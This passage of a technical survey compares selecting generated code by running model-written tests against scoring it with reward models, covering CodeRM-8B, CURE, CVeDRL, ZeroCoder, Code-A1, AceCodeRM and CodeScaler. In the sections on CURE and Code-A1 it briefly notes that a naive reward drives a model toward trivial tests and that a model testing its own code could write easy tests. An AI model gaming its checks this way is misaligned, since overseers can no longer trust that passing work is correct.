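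More test suites improved selection for every combination of models tested. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, selection improved by 11 points for candidates from Llama3-8B and 5 points for those from Llama3-70B. Gemma-2-27B was a much worse test writer than Llama3.1-70B when each wrote one suite, but about equal when each wrote 100. More candidates also usually helped, although in one setting accuracy fell as their number grew.

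Extra test suites helped most on harder problems. Ma and colleagues found this by removing the problems that had no correct candidate and dividing the rest into five difficulty groups by the share of candidates that were correct. The result makes sense because even a poor choice is likely to be correct on an easy problem.

The quality of individual test suites imperfectly predicts how well many suites together select programs. The next table uses candidates from Llama3.1-8B on HumanEval+. The middle two columns follow from Ma and colleagues' reported accuracy and error rates. For the last column, the candidates that pass the most suites count as accepted and all others as rejected.

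| Test writer | Accuracy of one suite | Correct programs one suite accepts | Wrong programs one suite accepts | Accuracy of 100 suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 60.0% | 30% | 6% | 74.2% |
| CodeRM-8B | 69.6% | 50% | 7% | 80.5% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 73.7% | 58% | 8% | 78.3% |

A single suite from CodeRM-8B rejects about half of correct programs. Counting the suites each program passes still works because a suite accepts wrong programs far less often than correct ones, which is the condition in CURE's theorem. Llama3.1-70B writes better individual suites, but 100 suites from CodeRM-8B select more accurately. Ma and colleagues suggest that CodeRM-8B's tests are more diverse, so their errors coincide less often.

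### The main comparison

In the main experiment, each method chose among 100 candidates, and those that run tests could call their test-writing model 100 times. These are the percentages of problems solved for the weakest and strongest of the four policy models.

| Selection method | Llama3-8B: HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o-mini: HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
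| Random candidate | 53.58 | 49.20 | 11.98 | 82.96 | 71.59 | 34.83 |
| ArmoRM | 62.20 | 48.40 | 13.10 | 83.50 | 69.00 | 36.31 |
| CodeT | 65.30 | 59.20 | 12.61 | 85.30 | 73.40 | 35.13 |
| CodeRM-8B | 72.01 | 66.71 | 15.21 | 86.38 | 75.20 | 39.20 |

CodeRM-8B raises Llama3-8B's score by 18.4 points on HumanEval+ but only 3.2 on LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o-mini gains between 3.4 and 4.4 points on each of the three benchmarks. The LiveCodeBench subset has only 168 problems, so the gains there are about five problems for Llama3-8B and seven for GPT-4o-mini.

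These gains are measured against a random candidate, and GPT-4o-mini's 3.4-point gain could disappear against greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is about as accurate as GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval+, and greedy decoding beat its average sample there by 5.9 points. Llama3-8B's gains on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are too large for a difference of that size to cancel.

ArmoRM, a general preference model that rates responses of all kinds, is the only scorer in the table that doesn't run code. On MBPP+, its selections were worse than chance for three of the four policy models. The table therefore shows that running tests beats a general scorer, but it includes no comparison with a reward model trained on code. However, ArmoRM did slightly better than CodeT on LiveCodeBench for all four policy models, so running tests doesn't always lead to a better choice.

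Ma and colleagues compared CodeT with counting passed tests, using Llama3.1-70B to write the tests for both. Llama3-8B scored 72.0% on HumanEval+ with counting and 65.3% with CodeT. Counting had earlier done worse than CodeT with the much older CodeGen model. The two methods used different test formats in the newer comparison, so the selection rule may not explain the gap.

Most of the benefit comes from running tests, even when the model that writes them is untrained. On MBPP+, a random candidate from Llama3-8B is correct 49.2% of the time. Selecting candidates with the untrained model's tests gives 63.3%, apparently for the same policy model, which is 14 points higher. Training the test writer, CodeRM-8B, adds three more points.

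### Giving harder problems more tests

Since extra suites help most on hard problems, Ma and colleagues tried to spend a fixed budget unevenly. A small classifier reads the language model's internal activations for a problem and predicts $\lambda$, the share of the policy model's candidates that would be correct. The value of spending $b$ units on the problem is then

$$q(b) = 1 - (1-\lambda)^b,$$

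and a greedy algorithm gives each successive unit to the problem where it raises $q$ the most. With ten units for two problems, one with $\lambda = 0.9$ and the other with $\lambda = 0.2$, the easy problem gets two and the hard one gets eight.

This added up to about 0.5 points on MBPP+, or two of its 378 problems, and less on HumanEval+. A better classifier would not help much on HumanEval+, because even the true values of $\lambda$ produced only a modest gain there. The formula is a more likely cause of the small gains. It comes from earlier work on how many candidates to sample, and gives the probability that at least one of $b$ *candidates* is correct. It does not account for whether another test would separate correct candidates from wrong ones, which determines that test's value. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit tests.

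### CURE's reward for a useful test

CodeRM-8B learned by imitating good tests, whereas CURE uses reinforcement learning. At each step, a single model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for a problem, and Wang and colleagues run all the programs on these tests and on trusted tests that come with the problem. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes.

The reward for a generated test comes from the theorem described earlier. Programs that pass every trusted test count as correct. If $W$ programs are wrong and $w_j$ of those pass test $j$, the reward is

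$$r_j = \begin{cases} W - w_j & \text{if every correct program passes test } j, \\ -w_j & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A correct test thus gains a point for each wrong program that fails it, and an incorrect test loses a point for each wrong program that passes it. The next table applies this reward to the three candidates from the first example, where A is correct, and compares it with a simpler reward based only on whether every correct program passes.

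| Test | Passed by | CURE's reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] → 2 | A, B, C | 0 | 1 |
| [5, 5, 4] → 4 | A | 2 | 1 |
| [10, 20, 30, 40] → 30 | A, B | 1 | 1 |
| [9, 9, 6, 3] → 9 | B | −1 | 0 |

The simple reward is the same for the first test, which catches nothing, as for the second, which catches both wrong programs. The model gets this reward most reliably by choosing easy inputs, because it is less likely to get their expected outputs wrong. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model toward trivial tests.

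When none of the 16 programs is correct, CURE's formula favors tests that no program passes, including tests with nonsensical expected outputs. This flaw would matter most on hard problems, unless the training procedure skips them.

CURE needs trusted tests during training, both to reward programs and to decide which programs count as correct. Unlike CodeRM-8B, it can be trained without known solutions. Neither method needs trusted tests or known solutions to select programs for a new problem.

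Wang and colleagues trained on 4,500 contest problems and tested on five benchmarks. Averaged over the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the accuracy of the generated tests rose by 37.8 points, single-program accuracy by 5.3 and best-of-16 accuracy by 9.0. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks, before and after training. The last column is the best-of-16 score minus the single-program score.

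| Base model | Test accuracy | Single program | Best-of-16 | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.3 → 60.0 | 30.2 → 34.5 | 36.5 → 45.8 | 6.3 → 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.2 → 82.9 | 35.8 → 42.1 | 45.2 → 53.8 | 9.4 → 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 52.4 → 78.5 | 63.4 → 64.9 | 69.0 → 70.8 | 5.6 → 5.9 |

Of the 9.0-point gain in best-of-16 accuracy, 5.3 points come from better programs and 3.7 from better selection. The reasoning model's generated tests became 26 points more accurate, but its gain from selection hardly changed, perhaps because its original tests were already good enough to separate most of the candidates that differed. Wang and colleagues ran best-of-16 only once per benchmark, so small differences in the last column could be noise.

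An experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the policy model better isolates the effect of the tests. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own tests, best-of-16 selection averaged 48.3% over the five benchmarks. With tests from the CURE-trained 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 53.8% at about half the cost. The same substitution gained only 1.8 points for the stronger GPT-4.1-mini.

### A test writer with 0.6 billion parameters

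CVeDRL shows that a good test writer can be very small. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B by reinforcement learning, running its tests on correct programs from CodeRM-8B's dataset. The model loses the most for a test that crashes and somewhat less for a wrong expected output. A passing test earns a reward that depends on branch coverage $c$, the share of the program's alternative paths that the test executes:

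$$\frac{e^{\alpha c} - 1}{e^{\alpha} - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 3$, 80% coverage earns a reward of 0.53 and full coverage earns 1. The last 20% of coverage, which often comes from branches that handle unusual inputs, therefore earns nearly as much as the first 80%. For complex programs, the method also gives larger rewards for passing tests and smaller penalties for wrong expected outputs. Unlike CURE, it uses coverage as a substitute for checking whether a test catches wrong programs.

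CVeDRL selected better than CodeRM-8B in all 12 combinations of policy model and benchmark, by 0.6 points on average. For Llama3-8B on HumanEval+, the two were nearly tied, at 72.14% and 72.13%. Training matters far more at this size than it did for CodeRM-8B. Selecting with tests from the untrained Qwen3-0.6B gave only 55.8%, barely above the 53.4% from picking a candidate at random.

The tie is surprising because CVeDRL's suites are much more accurate. On HumanEval+, 85.9% of them pass, compared with 32.8% of CodeRM-8B's. Length explains part of the difference, since CodeRM-8B writes about seven checks per suite and CVeDRL writes between two and three. If errors were independent, a single check would be correct about 86% of the time for CodeRM-8B and 94% for CVeDRL. With 100 suites, CodeRM-8B's frequent errors do little harm as long as wrong programs also fail the faulty suites.

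Suite quality matters more when there are fewer suites. CVeDRL's results level off at about ten suites, and with five it clearly beats the larger test writers on Llama3-8B's candidates. Shi and colleagues derive a formula for the number of suites needed. It gives 71 when 70% of checks are correct and 21 when 85% are. The formula assumes that a correct check exposes a bug whenever it runs the faulty branch. That is optimistic, because candidate B in the earlier example runs the same code on every list but fails only on some.

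The paper also claims that inference is more than 20 times faster than CodeRM-8B's. That figure compares tokens per second per parameter, a measure that favors small models. The measured time per step fell from 1.78 to 0.66 seconds, a factor of 2.7. An 8-billion-parameter version of CVeDRL took 1.00 seconds, which means that much of the improvement comes from the training method rather than the model's size.

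### Training without trusted tests

ZeroCoder does not use the trusted tests that CURE relies on. Fan and colleagues have one model write eight programs and eight tests per problem, run them against each other, and use a selection rule such as CodeT or B4 to pick the programs that are probably correct. Those programs receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. A test receives a reward if one of the selected programs passes it.

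Tests that accept every program would also earn that reward. Fan and colleagues therefore make small changes to the selected program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and give a test extra reward for each altered version it rejects. Removing this extra reward lowered the average coding score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 42.2% to 35.3%, close to the untrained model's 34.7%.

These scores measure a single program written by the trained model, without selection at test time. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the following results under four levels of supervision.

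| Training | Average coding score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| ZeroCoder, no trusted tests | 35.1–39.8% |
| ZeroCoder, 10 labeled problems | 42.2% |
| Trusted solutions and tests throughout | 43.2% |

The 39.8% that the paper emphasizes came from the best of four settings for the selection rule, and the other three scored between 35.1% and 36.3%. Someone without trusted tests could not reliably choose the best setting. Using the ten labeled problems to readjust the rule during training solves this. When the researchers used the same ten problems only as extra training examples, the fixed rules scored between 35.0% and 37.4%, so the adjustment accounts for most of the gain.

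Two simpler methods lowered the model's score. It fell to 31.1% when the model was trained on a fixed set of its own tests, and to 32.9% when it was trained on newly written tests without training the test writer. A model can therefore learn from its own tests, but only if its test writing also improves.

### A coder and a tester with opposing goals

ZeroCoder and CURE each use one model to write both programs and tests. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than CURE, trains a separate model for each role. Training gives the coder a higher reward when its programs pass the tests and the tester a higher reward when they fail. The tester sees the program, so it can target specific weaknesses in it. Showing the program to a single model with both roles would be risky, because the model could write easy tests for its own code.

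A tester rewarded only for making programs fail could write wrong expected outputs. Code-A1 prevents this by running every test on a known solution and correcting any wrong outputs. Half of the tester's reward is for valid tests, including correct predictions of the output, and the other half is for tests that are harder than those the coder failed before. The method also keeps a list of failed tests and runs new programs on them to prevent old bugs from returning.

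Code-A1 raised the 7-billion-parameter coder's average score on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench from 68.4% to 70.7%, compared with 70.4% after training on the dataset's own tests. The 3-billion-parameter coder scored 60.8% before training, 66.2% with Code-A1 and 65.1% with the dataset's tests. The paper calls the dataset's tests human-annotated, but the problems come from KodCode, whose tests GPT-4o wrote. The results therefore show that adversarial training can match training on a good set of fixed tests, but they probably don't show that it can match training on tests written by people.

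Wang and colleagues also used the 3-billion-parameter tester to choose among 16 programs, this time without showing it the programs. For the untrained coder's programs, the average score was 60.8% without selection, 65.1% with tests from an untrained model, and 65.8% with tests from the trained one. For the trained coder's programs, the scores were 66.2%, 67.5% and 67.8%. As with CodeRM-8B, most of the gain came from running tests at all, and training the test writer added less than a percentage point.

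## Reward models and executed tests compared on the same programs

AceCoder's results can't be compared directly with CodeRM-8B's because the two experiments used different candidates and measured gains from different baselines. In two other experiments, reward models and generated tests scored the same programs. Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA built special sets of good and bad programs, while Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with CURE on ordinary samples.

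### Five programs per problem

Ficek and colleagues had GPT-4o write many programs for each problem in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They prompted it for correct solutions and, separately, for "somewhat incorrect" ones. For the incorrect ones, they suggested bugs, such as mishandling negative numbers or ignoring the last element of a list, and told the model not to hint at the mistake.

The researchers ran every program on the hidden tests. When several had the same pass rate, they kept the fastest, and they dropped programs that failed completely because of crashes. They then chose five programs per problem with pass rates spread as evenly as possible from 100% to nearly zero. They added 25 programs by hand where this procedure found too few. The resulting benchmarks are HE-R+, with 164 problems, and MBPP-R+, with 378.

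Since no two programs for a problem have the same pass rate, exactly one of the five is correct. A random pick finds it 20% of the time. The benchmarks use four metrics:

- Top-1 accuracy is the share of problems for which a method ranks the correct program first.
- Bottom-1 accuracy is the share for which it ranks the worst program last.
- Spearman's $\rho$ measures how well the whole ranking matches the true one, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match.
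- Mean absolute error is the average gap between a program's estimated and actual pass rates.

Ties earn partial credit. In the earlier example with four tests, A and B tie for first place, which counts as half a success.

For five programs without ties, $\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{20}\sum_i d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a program's assigned rank and its true rank. A method that always puts the correct program first and orders the other four at random would be a perfect selector, but it would average a $\rho$ of only 0.5 and a Bottom-1 accuracy of only 25%.

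The mean absolute error is less useful here. Ficek and colleagues rescale each reward model's scores so that its highest-scored program gets 1 and its lowest-scored gets 0, which matches the range built into the sets. The errors run from 0.18 to 0.31, and guessing 50% for every program in an evenly spread set would give 0.30.

### Picking the correct program

Thirteen language models each wrote ten tests per problem without seeing the programs. Four reward models scored the same programs. The table shows selected results, with accuracies in percent.

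| Method | HE-R+: Top-1 | $\rho$ | Bottom-1 | MBPP-R+: Top-1 | $\rho$ | Bottom-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 68.3 | 0.65 | 62.8 | 70.9 | 0.52 | 40.5 |
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.2 | 0.75 | 73.8 | 60.1 | 0.63 | 68.3 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 77.4 | 0.68 | 53.5 | 74.9 | 0.57 | 39.2 |
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.1 | 0.83 | 80.7 | 68.5 | 0.72 | 73.9 |
| Nemotron4-340B-Reward | 76.2 | 0.67 | 59.2 | 75.1 | 0.59 | 46.0 |
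| Tests by DeepSeek-R1 | 83.8 | 0.85 | 81.4 | 77.5 | 0.74 | 75.7 |
| Tests by o3-mini | 88.2 | 0.85 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 0.78 | 80.1 |

The first four rows are the most informative because AceCodeRM-7B and AceCodeRM-32B are fine-tuned versions of the two Qwen2.5-Coder models, so at each size the same base network either scores the programs or writes tests for them. On HE-R+, the tests pick the correct program on only five more problems than the reward model at the smaller size and three more at the larger. On MBPP-R+, the reward models pick the correct program on about 41 and 24 more problems than the tests. AceCodeRM-32B also beats the tests written by each of the nine non-reasoning models, including those with 70 billion parameters or more.

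The split probably arises because MBPP's problem statements are short and leave details open. One problem requires a function that takes two tuples (fixed lists of values) and checks whether each element of the second is smaller than the matching element of the first, but the statement doesn't mention empty tuples. In reasoning that Ficek and colleagues reproduce, one test writer chooses True for that case. This is a sensible guess, but test writers have to guess often, and some guesses will be wrong. A reward model doesn't have to specify an output for any particular input.

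Tests written by stronger models overcome this disadvantage. With o3-mini's tests, selection beats AceCodeRM-32B by 10.8 points on HE-R+ and 5.0 on MBPP-R+. None of the four reward models is built on a reasoning model, so these results don't show that running tests works better when both methods use equally strong models. Running tests does have a practical advantage, because anyone can switch to a stronger test writer as soon as one is available, while a stronger reward model requires a new training run.

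More tests also help. Going from 5 to 25 tests raised DeepSeek-R1's Top-1 accuracy from 78.4% to 91.6% on HE-R+ and from 69.1% to 80.3% on MBPP-R+. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B matched AceCodeRM-32B on HE-R+ with five tests, but on MBPP-R+ it reached only 72.5% with 25 tests, still 2.4 points behind. The scores are noisy, though. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller reasoning model, scored 83.7% on HE-R+ with 15 tests and 78.0% with 20, so a difference of two or three points on that benchmark means little.

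Ficek and colleagues also tried including a possibly incorrect program in the prompt when asking models to write tests. Every model did markedly worse, even when the prompt warned against trusting the program. This agrees with the earlier finding by Konstantinou and colleagues.

### Ordering the wrong programs

The two methods differ much more in how often they identify the worst program. AceCodeRM-32B does so on 53.5% of HE-R+ problems, compared with 80.7% for the tests generated by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. On MBPP-R+, the figures are 39.2% and 73.9%. The reward model's results on MBPP-R+ are not far from those of the hypothetical selector that finds the correct program and orders the rest at random.

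AceCoder's training pairs are one possible explanation. Five programs with pass rates of 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 5% form ten possible pairs, but AceCoder's rule accepts only the three that pair the correct program with those at 50%, 25% and 5%. The network would not learn from these pairs how to order two wrong programs.

This can't be the whole explanation, because two general-purpose Nemotron reward models from NVIDIA have the same weakness. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the order of incorrect programs is partly subjective, and the running example supports them. Candidate B passes two of the three correct tests and candidate C passes one, but a programmer might well prefer C because it handles duplicates properly and needs only a different index. Pass rates don't measure how close a program is to being correct.

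On the set built from the original HumanEval tests, the reward models' Bottom-1 accuracy falls to between 16.5% and 29.3%. Random guessing would score at least 22%, since each problem has 4.5 programs on average. But the models' rank correlations are slightly higher than on HE-R+, so the drop may come from how the accuracy is calculated rather than from a real failure.

This matters when a system uses the scores of all the candidates, as reinforcement learning does, but not in best-of-N selection, where only the top-ranked program counts.

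### How the sets differ from sampled candidates

AceCodeRM-32B recovers 72% of the gap between a random pick and a perfect selector on HE-R+, and 69% on MBPP-R+. On AceCoder's own samples at N = 64, it recovered between 29% and 51%, depending on the policy model. The benchmarks and the number of candidates differ, but much of the difference in recovery probably comes from how Ficek and colleagues chose the programs.

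Most of the wrong programs fail on many inputs. A program that gives the right output on 75% of inputs has a 6% chance of passing ten correct tests with randomly chosen inputs, while one that is right on 98% of inputs has an 82% chance. Strong policy models produce many of these nearly correct programs, but a set with evenly spread pass rates contains few of them. This makes the task easier for executed tests, and also for the reward models, because AceCoder trained them on pairs with a wide gap in pass rate.

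The planted bugs probably favor the tests. GPT-4o usually had to understand a problem to break its solution on request, and the prompt suggested breaking cases that test writers commonly try, such as negative numbers and duplicates. When an ordinary sample is wrong, it is often because the model misread the problem. A test writer may misread it the same way and reward the mistake, which rarely happens with planted bugs.

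The source of the programs may also favor the reward models. The paper's description suggests that the correct program is the benchmark's own reference solution, while GPT-4o wrote most of the others. If so, a reward model could distinguish the correct program by its style, or because a well-known solution appeared in its training data, and executed tests can't use either cue.

These sets therefore measure whether a method can distinguish a correct program from clearly different wrong ones. They are well suited to comparing test writers, but they can't measure how often either method would choose correctly among 64 attempts by one model, where several attempts may share the same subtle error.

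### CodeScaler and CURE on eight samples

Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on programs from ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, the model trained with CURE. The model generated eight candidate programs per problem at a temperature of 0.6. In the CURE condition, it also generated eight tests, and the program that passed the most tests was selected. CodeScaler, AceCodeRM-7B and the general reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B also each selected from eight candidates.

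On LiveCodeBench, CURE's tests selected a correct program for 43.6% of problems, CodeScaler for 41.3% and the Skywork model for 37.7%. Zhu and colleagues describe CodeScaler as comparable to CURE and consistently better than the other two reward models across five benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues, who developed CURE, tested the same policy model with 16 programs and 16 tests. Their results roughly show how test-count selection performs on each benchmark. LiveBench, which appears in both papers, regularly adds new questions.

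| Benchmark | One program | CodeScaler, N = 8 | CURE, N = 16, 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 37.1 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| MBPP | 70.2 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.2 | 41.3 | 42.7 |
| CodeContests | 25.9 | 36.8 | 34.1 |
| Codeforces | 8.2 | 13.3 | 16.1 |
| Average | 34.5 | 44.2 | 45.8 |

The CodeScaler column comes from Zhu and colleagues, and the other two come from Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used twice as many candidates, a higher temperature and partly different problems, so small differences between the columns are not meaningful. Both methods add about ten points to the accuracy of a single program, which is consistent with calling them comparable.

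The table also shows why CodeScaler's two best-of-8 averages differ. The 44.15% average covers all five benchmarks, while the 42.88% average leaves out LiveBench, as do the averages for the other two reward models. On the other four benchmarks, CodeScaler therefore leads the Skywork model by 1.7 points, rather than 3.0, and AceCodeRM-7B by 2.4.

On LiveBench, the version of CodeScaler trained with the looser 0.7 threshold for labels scored slightly higher than the all-pass version, 50.0% to 49.2%, although it scored lower on the other four benchmarks.

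### What selection costs

Zhu and colleagues write the time per problem as a sum of steps. With $N$ candidates and $M$ tests, running tests takes

$$L_{\text{tests}} = N\,T_{\text{gen}} + M\,T_{\text{test}} + N M\,T_{\text{exec}},$$

and scoring with a reward model takes

$$L_{\text{RM}} = N\,T_{\text{gen}} + N\,T_{\text{RM}}.$$

Here $T_{\text{gen}}$ is the time to generate one candidate, $T_{\text{test}}$ the time to generate one test, $T_{\text{exec}}$ the time to run one program on one test, and $T_{\text{RM}}$ the time to score one candidate.

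On 467 Codeforces problems with a single A100 graphics processor, CURE took 979.3 seconds to write tests and 516.7 seconds to run programs, or 3.20 seconds per problem in total. CodeScaler was about ten times faster, taking 146.1 seconds for scoring, or 0.31 seconds per problem.

With eight candidates and eight tests per problem, these totals imply 0.262 seconds per test written, 0.0173 per run and 0.0391 per candidate scored. Without the time to generate candidates, which both methods share, the ratio of the two costs is

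$$\frac{M}{T_{\text{RM}}}\left(\frac{T_{\text{test}}}{N} + T_{\text{exec}}\right).$$

The ratio grows in proportion to the number of tests. It shrinks as candidates are added, because the candidates share tests, but it never falls below $M\,T_{\text{exec}}/T_{\text{RM}}$, which is 3.5 for eight tests. The next table applies the measured times to other settings. Zhu and colleagues don't report $T_{\text{gen}}$, so the last column assumes that writing a program takes as long as writing a test.

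| Candidates | Tests | Running tests | Reward model | Ratio | Ratio including candidate generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.80 s | 0.31 s | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.20 s | 0.31 s | 10.2 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 8 | 10.9 s | 2.5 s | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 64 | 87.6 s | 2.5 s | 35.0 | 5.4 |

The tenfold speedup therefore applies only to one setting and only to the selection step. Zhu and colleagues define latency as the time from the prompt to the final answer, but their measured figures leave out candidate generation. Including it would bring the speedup closer to two under the assumption above. If each program took ten times as long to run, the speedup for eight candidates and eight tests would rise from 10 to 42, or from 2.2 to 6.3 with candidate generation included.

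The measured times are also averages over a large batch, in which the hardware works on many problems at once. They are a good guide to the time needed to process thousands of problems. The ratio might differ for a user waiting for one answer, since a system can write the tests while it writes the candidates and run many programs in parallel.

A reward model like CodeScaler needs only one pass per candidate, while running every test on every candidate takes $NM\,T_{\text{exec}}$. Wang and colleagues argue the opposite, that reusing tests across candidates avoids the "quadratic complexity" of reward models, but that complexity would apply to a judge that compares every pair of candidates.

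Because the reward model is faster, comparing the methods at the same N is arguably unfair to it. Under the same assumption about candidate generation, CodeScaler could select from about 17 candidates instead of eight in the 5.3 seconds CURE takes per problem. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal time.

### Advantages on each side

Several choices in the experiment affect the result, and they don't all point the same way.

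ReasonFlux-Coder-7B was trained to write tests that expose errors in its own programs, so its tests should suit these candidates unusually well. CodeScaler was trained on programs from Qwen3-8B-Base and had to score programs from a different model. However, a model that writes both the programs and the tests can make the same mistake in both.

CURE can use different models to write the programs and the tests, as Wang and colleagues showed in their own experiment with GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless say they chose this policy model because CURE requires one model to write both. The 4-billion-parameter test writer from the GPT-4o-mini experiment was available and writes more accurate tests than the 7-billion-parameter model used here, but it is a reasoning model and would probably take longer to write each test.

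Eight tests is also a small number. Ma and colleagues used up to 100 suites, and Ficek and colleagues still saw gains beyond ten tests with a strong test writer. Using 25 tests would probably improve CURE's accuracy, but would raise the cost ratio from 10 to 32.

The LiveCodeBench result may favor CodeScaler, whose training data, DeepCoder, includes LiveCodeBench problems published up to July 2024. Zhu and colleagues say they evaluate only on later problems, but the best-of-8 scores look high for those problems. On them, a single program from their best 14-billion-parameter policy model is correct only 27.6% of the time. CURE's 43.6% is much closer to the 42.7% that Wang and colleagues measured for the same policy model on an older version of the benchmark. If the best-of-8 comparison used the older problems, CodeScaler had trained on some of them and still did slightly worse than the tests.

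### Programs that look right

CodeScaler's mistakes show what a scorer can miss when it doesn't run the code. In one problem, a string of zeros (white) and ones (black) represents a row of balls, and the task is to find the fewest swaps of neighboring balls needed to move all the black ones to the right. The correct program goes through the string from left to right and, at each white ball, adds the number of black balls already passed. An incorrect program does the same from right to left, so it counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left.

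Zhu and colleagues report reward model scores of 3.97 for the correct program and 7.53 for the incorrect one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply a 97% probability that the incorrect program is better. Yet the incorrect program fails on the input 01, where it returns 1 although the balls are already in order and the answer is 0.

The incorrect program is 2.4 times as long and has a comment on nearly every step. Zhu and colleagues examined 347 groups of candidates in which the top-scoring program failed. The failed programs were 28% longer than the top-scoring programs that were correct, and they contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. The researchers conclude that CodeScaler partly uses length as a proxy for quality. Harder problems could produce the same pattern, since they require longer programs and lead to more mistakes. The balls example is stronger evidence because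 both programs attempt the same problem, but it is only one case.

RM-Bench tests for this kind of bias by varying how polished the correct and incorrect responses look. The incorrect response is more polished on the hard level, and the correct response is more polished on the easy level. A reward model that ignored presentation would score the same on both. Only the first column of scores in the next table is specific to code.

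| Reward model | Code | All domains | Hard | Easy | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 66.9 | 72.2 | 62.2 | 79.9 | 17.7 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 72.1 | 76.1 | 65.5 | 84.5 | 19.0 |
| Skywork, 1.7B | 72.3 | 76.6 | 54.5 | 92.8 | 38.3 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 73.1 | 78.8 | 61.5 | 91.7 | 30.2 |
| Skywork, 8B | 73.6 | 81.4 | 67.0 | 91.8 | 24.8 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 76.9 | 84.1 | 71.8 | 92.5 | 20.7 |

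(Zhu and colleagues print 78.3 as AceCodeRM-32B's easy score, the same as its score on the middle level. The other figures imply 84.5.)

Further training on test results made the Skywork models less sensitive to presentation, narrowing the gap by 8.1 points at the smallest size and 4.1 at the largest. AceCodeRM-7B has the smallest gap, although its overall accuracy is the lowest. Labels from tests seem to make reward models less sensitive to presentation, and AceCoder's result suggests that synthetic tests can do this too.

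Zhu and colleagues point out that their 1.7-billion-parameter model beats AceCodeRM-32B on this benchmark. The Skywork model they started from also beats it, so the result is mostly due to the starting model.

A scorer could also take the results of running a program as input. *BigCodeArena* (2025) tests this with about 4,700 human votes between pairs of programs. General models predicted the votes with and without execution results such as logs and screenshots. Most were more accurate with the results, but a minority were less accurate, including InternVL3-78B, which fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The votes record people's preferences, which do not always favor the correct program, and the experiment included no generated tests.

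### Scorers trained on synthetic tests

Most of the CodeScaler comparison provides little evidence about synthetic labels, because CodeScaler was trained using DeepCoder's curated tests. The two AceCodeRM models are the only reward models in either experiment trained on labels from synthetic tests.

The best evidence for the reward models is the comparison with their own base models. Running ten tests written by the base model selects programs about as well as AceCodeRM on HE-R+ and clearly worse on MBPP-R+. For programs with fairly obvious faults, training on noisy synthetic labels can therefore produce a scorer that matches or beats running a modest number of tests written by a model of the same size. Of the four reasoning models that wrote tests, only DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini beat AceCodeRM-32B on both benchmarks.

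AceCodeRM-7B does worse than CodeScaler on ordinary samples, but usually only slightly. Zhu and colleagues also had three reward models choose among eight programs by two non-Qwen policy models on 239 CodeContests problems.

| Policy model | One program | Skywork | AceCodeRM-7B | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 18.4 | 21.8 | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 | 21.8 |

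CodeScaler leads AceCodeRM-7B by three problems in the first row and four in the second. AceCodeRM-7B achieves 81% and 71% of CodeScaler's gain over a single program. It also does slightly better than the Skywork model, which was ahead of it on ReasonFlux-Coder-7B's programs.

The remaining gap between AceCodeRM-7B and CodeScaler can't be attributed to the labels alone, because CodeScaler also has a newer base that was already a strong reward model, and its training programs came from a reinforcement learning run. Neither experiment compares AceCodeRM with tests written by its own base model on ordinary samples, where subtle errors and shared misreadings are common. The MBPP-R+ result is therefore the main evidence that a scorer trained on synthetic tests can select better programs than running those tests does.

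## Evidence from repairs to whole repositories

In most of the experiments so far, a candidate is a single function or a short program. In SWE-bench Verified, a candidate is a patch, a set of changed lines meant to fix a reported issue in a large software project. An agent writes the patch over dozens of steps and leaves a long record of its reasoning, its commands and their output.

Choosing a candidate becomes harder with both tests and reward models. Running a test requires a working copy of the project with the right version of every package it depends on. A generated test must also be a reproduction test, which fails on the current code because of the reported bug and passes once the bug is fixed. Writing one requires some understanding of the project. A reward model can avoid running or writing tests by reading the patch, the record of the agent's work, or both. But the record is long,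 and it mixes real evidence, such as the output of a script, with the agent's statements that the fix works.

Checking a patch is easier in one way when it applies to a whole repository, because a real project already has tests, and a patch that breaks them is probably wrong. No one has to write these regression tests, and their expected outputs are fairly reliable.

### Two selectors and their combination

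*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared tests and a reward model on the same patches. Its agent, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solves 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. For the comparison, the agent made 26 attempts at each of the 500 problems, and at least one succeeded on 64.4% of them.

A second 32-billion-parameter model, the testing agent, writes the tests. It was trained on 2,203 records of Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing the same job. It explores the repository, looks at the existing tests, runs draft tests and produces a script with 10 tests. The selection step keeps the patches that pass the most regression tests, then submits the one among them that passes the most generated tests.

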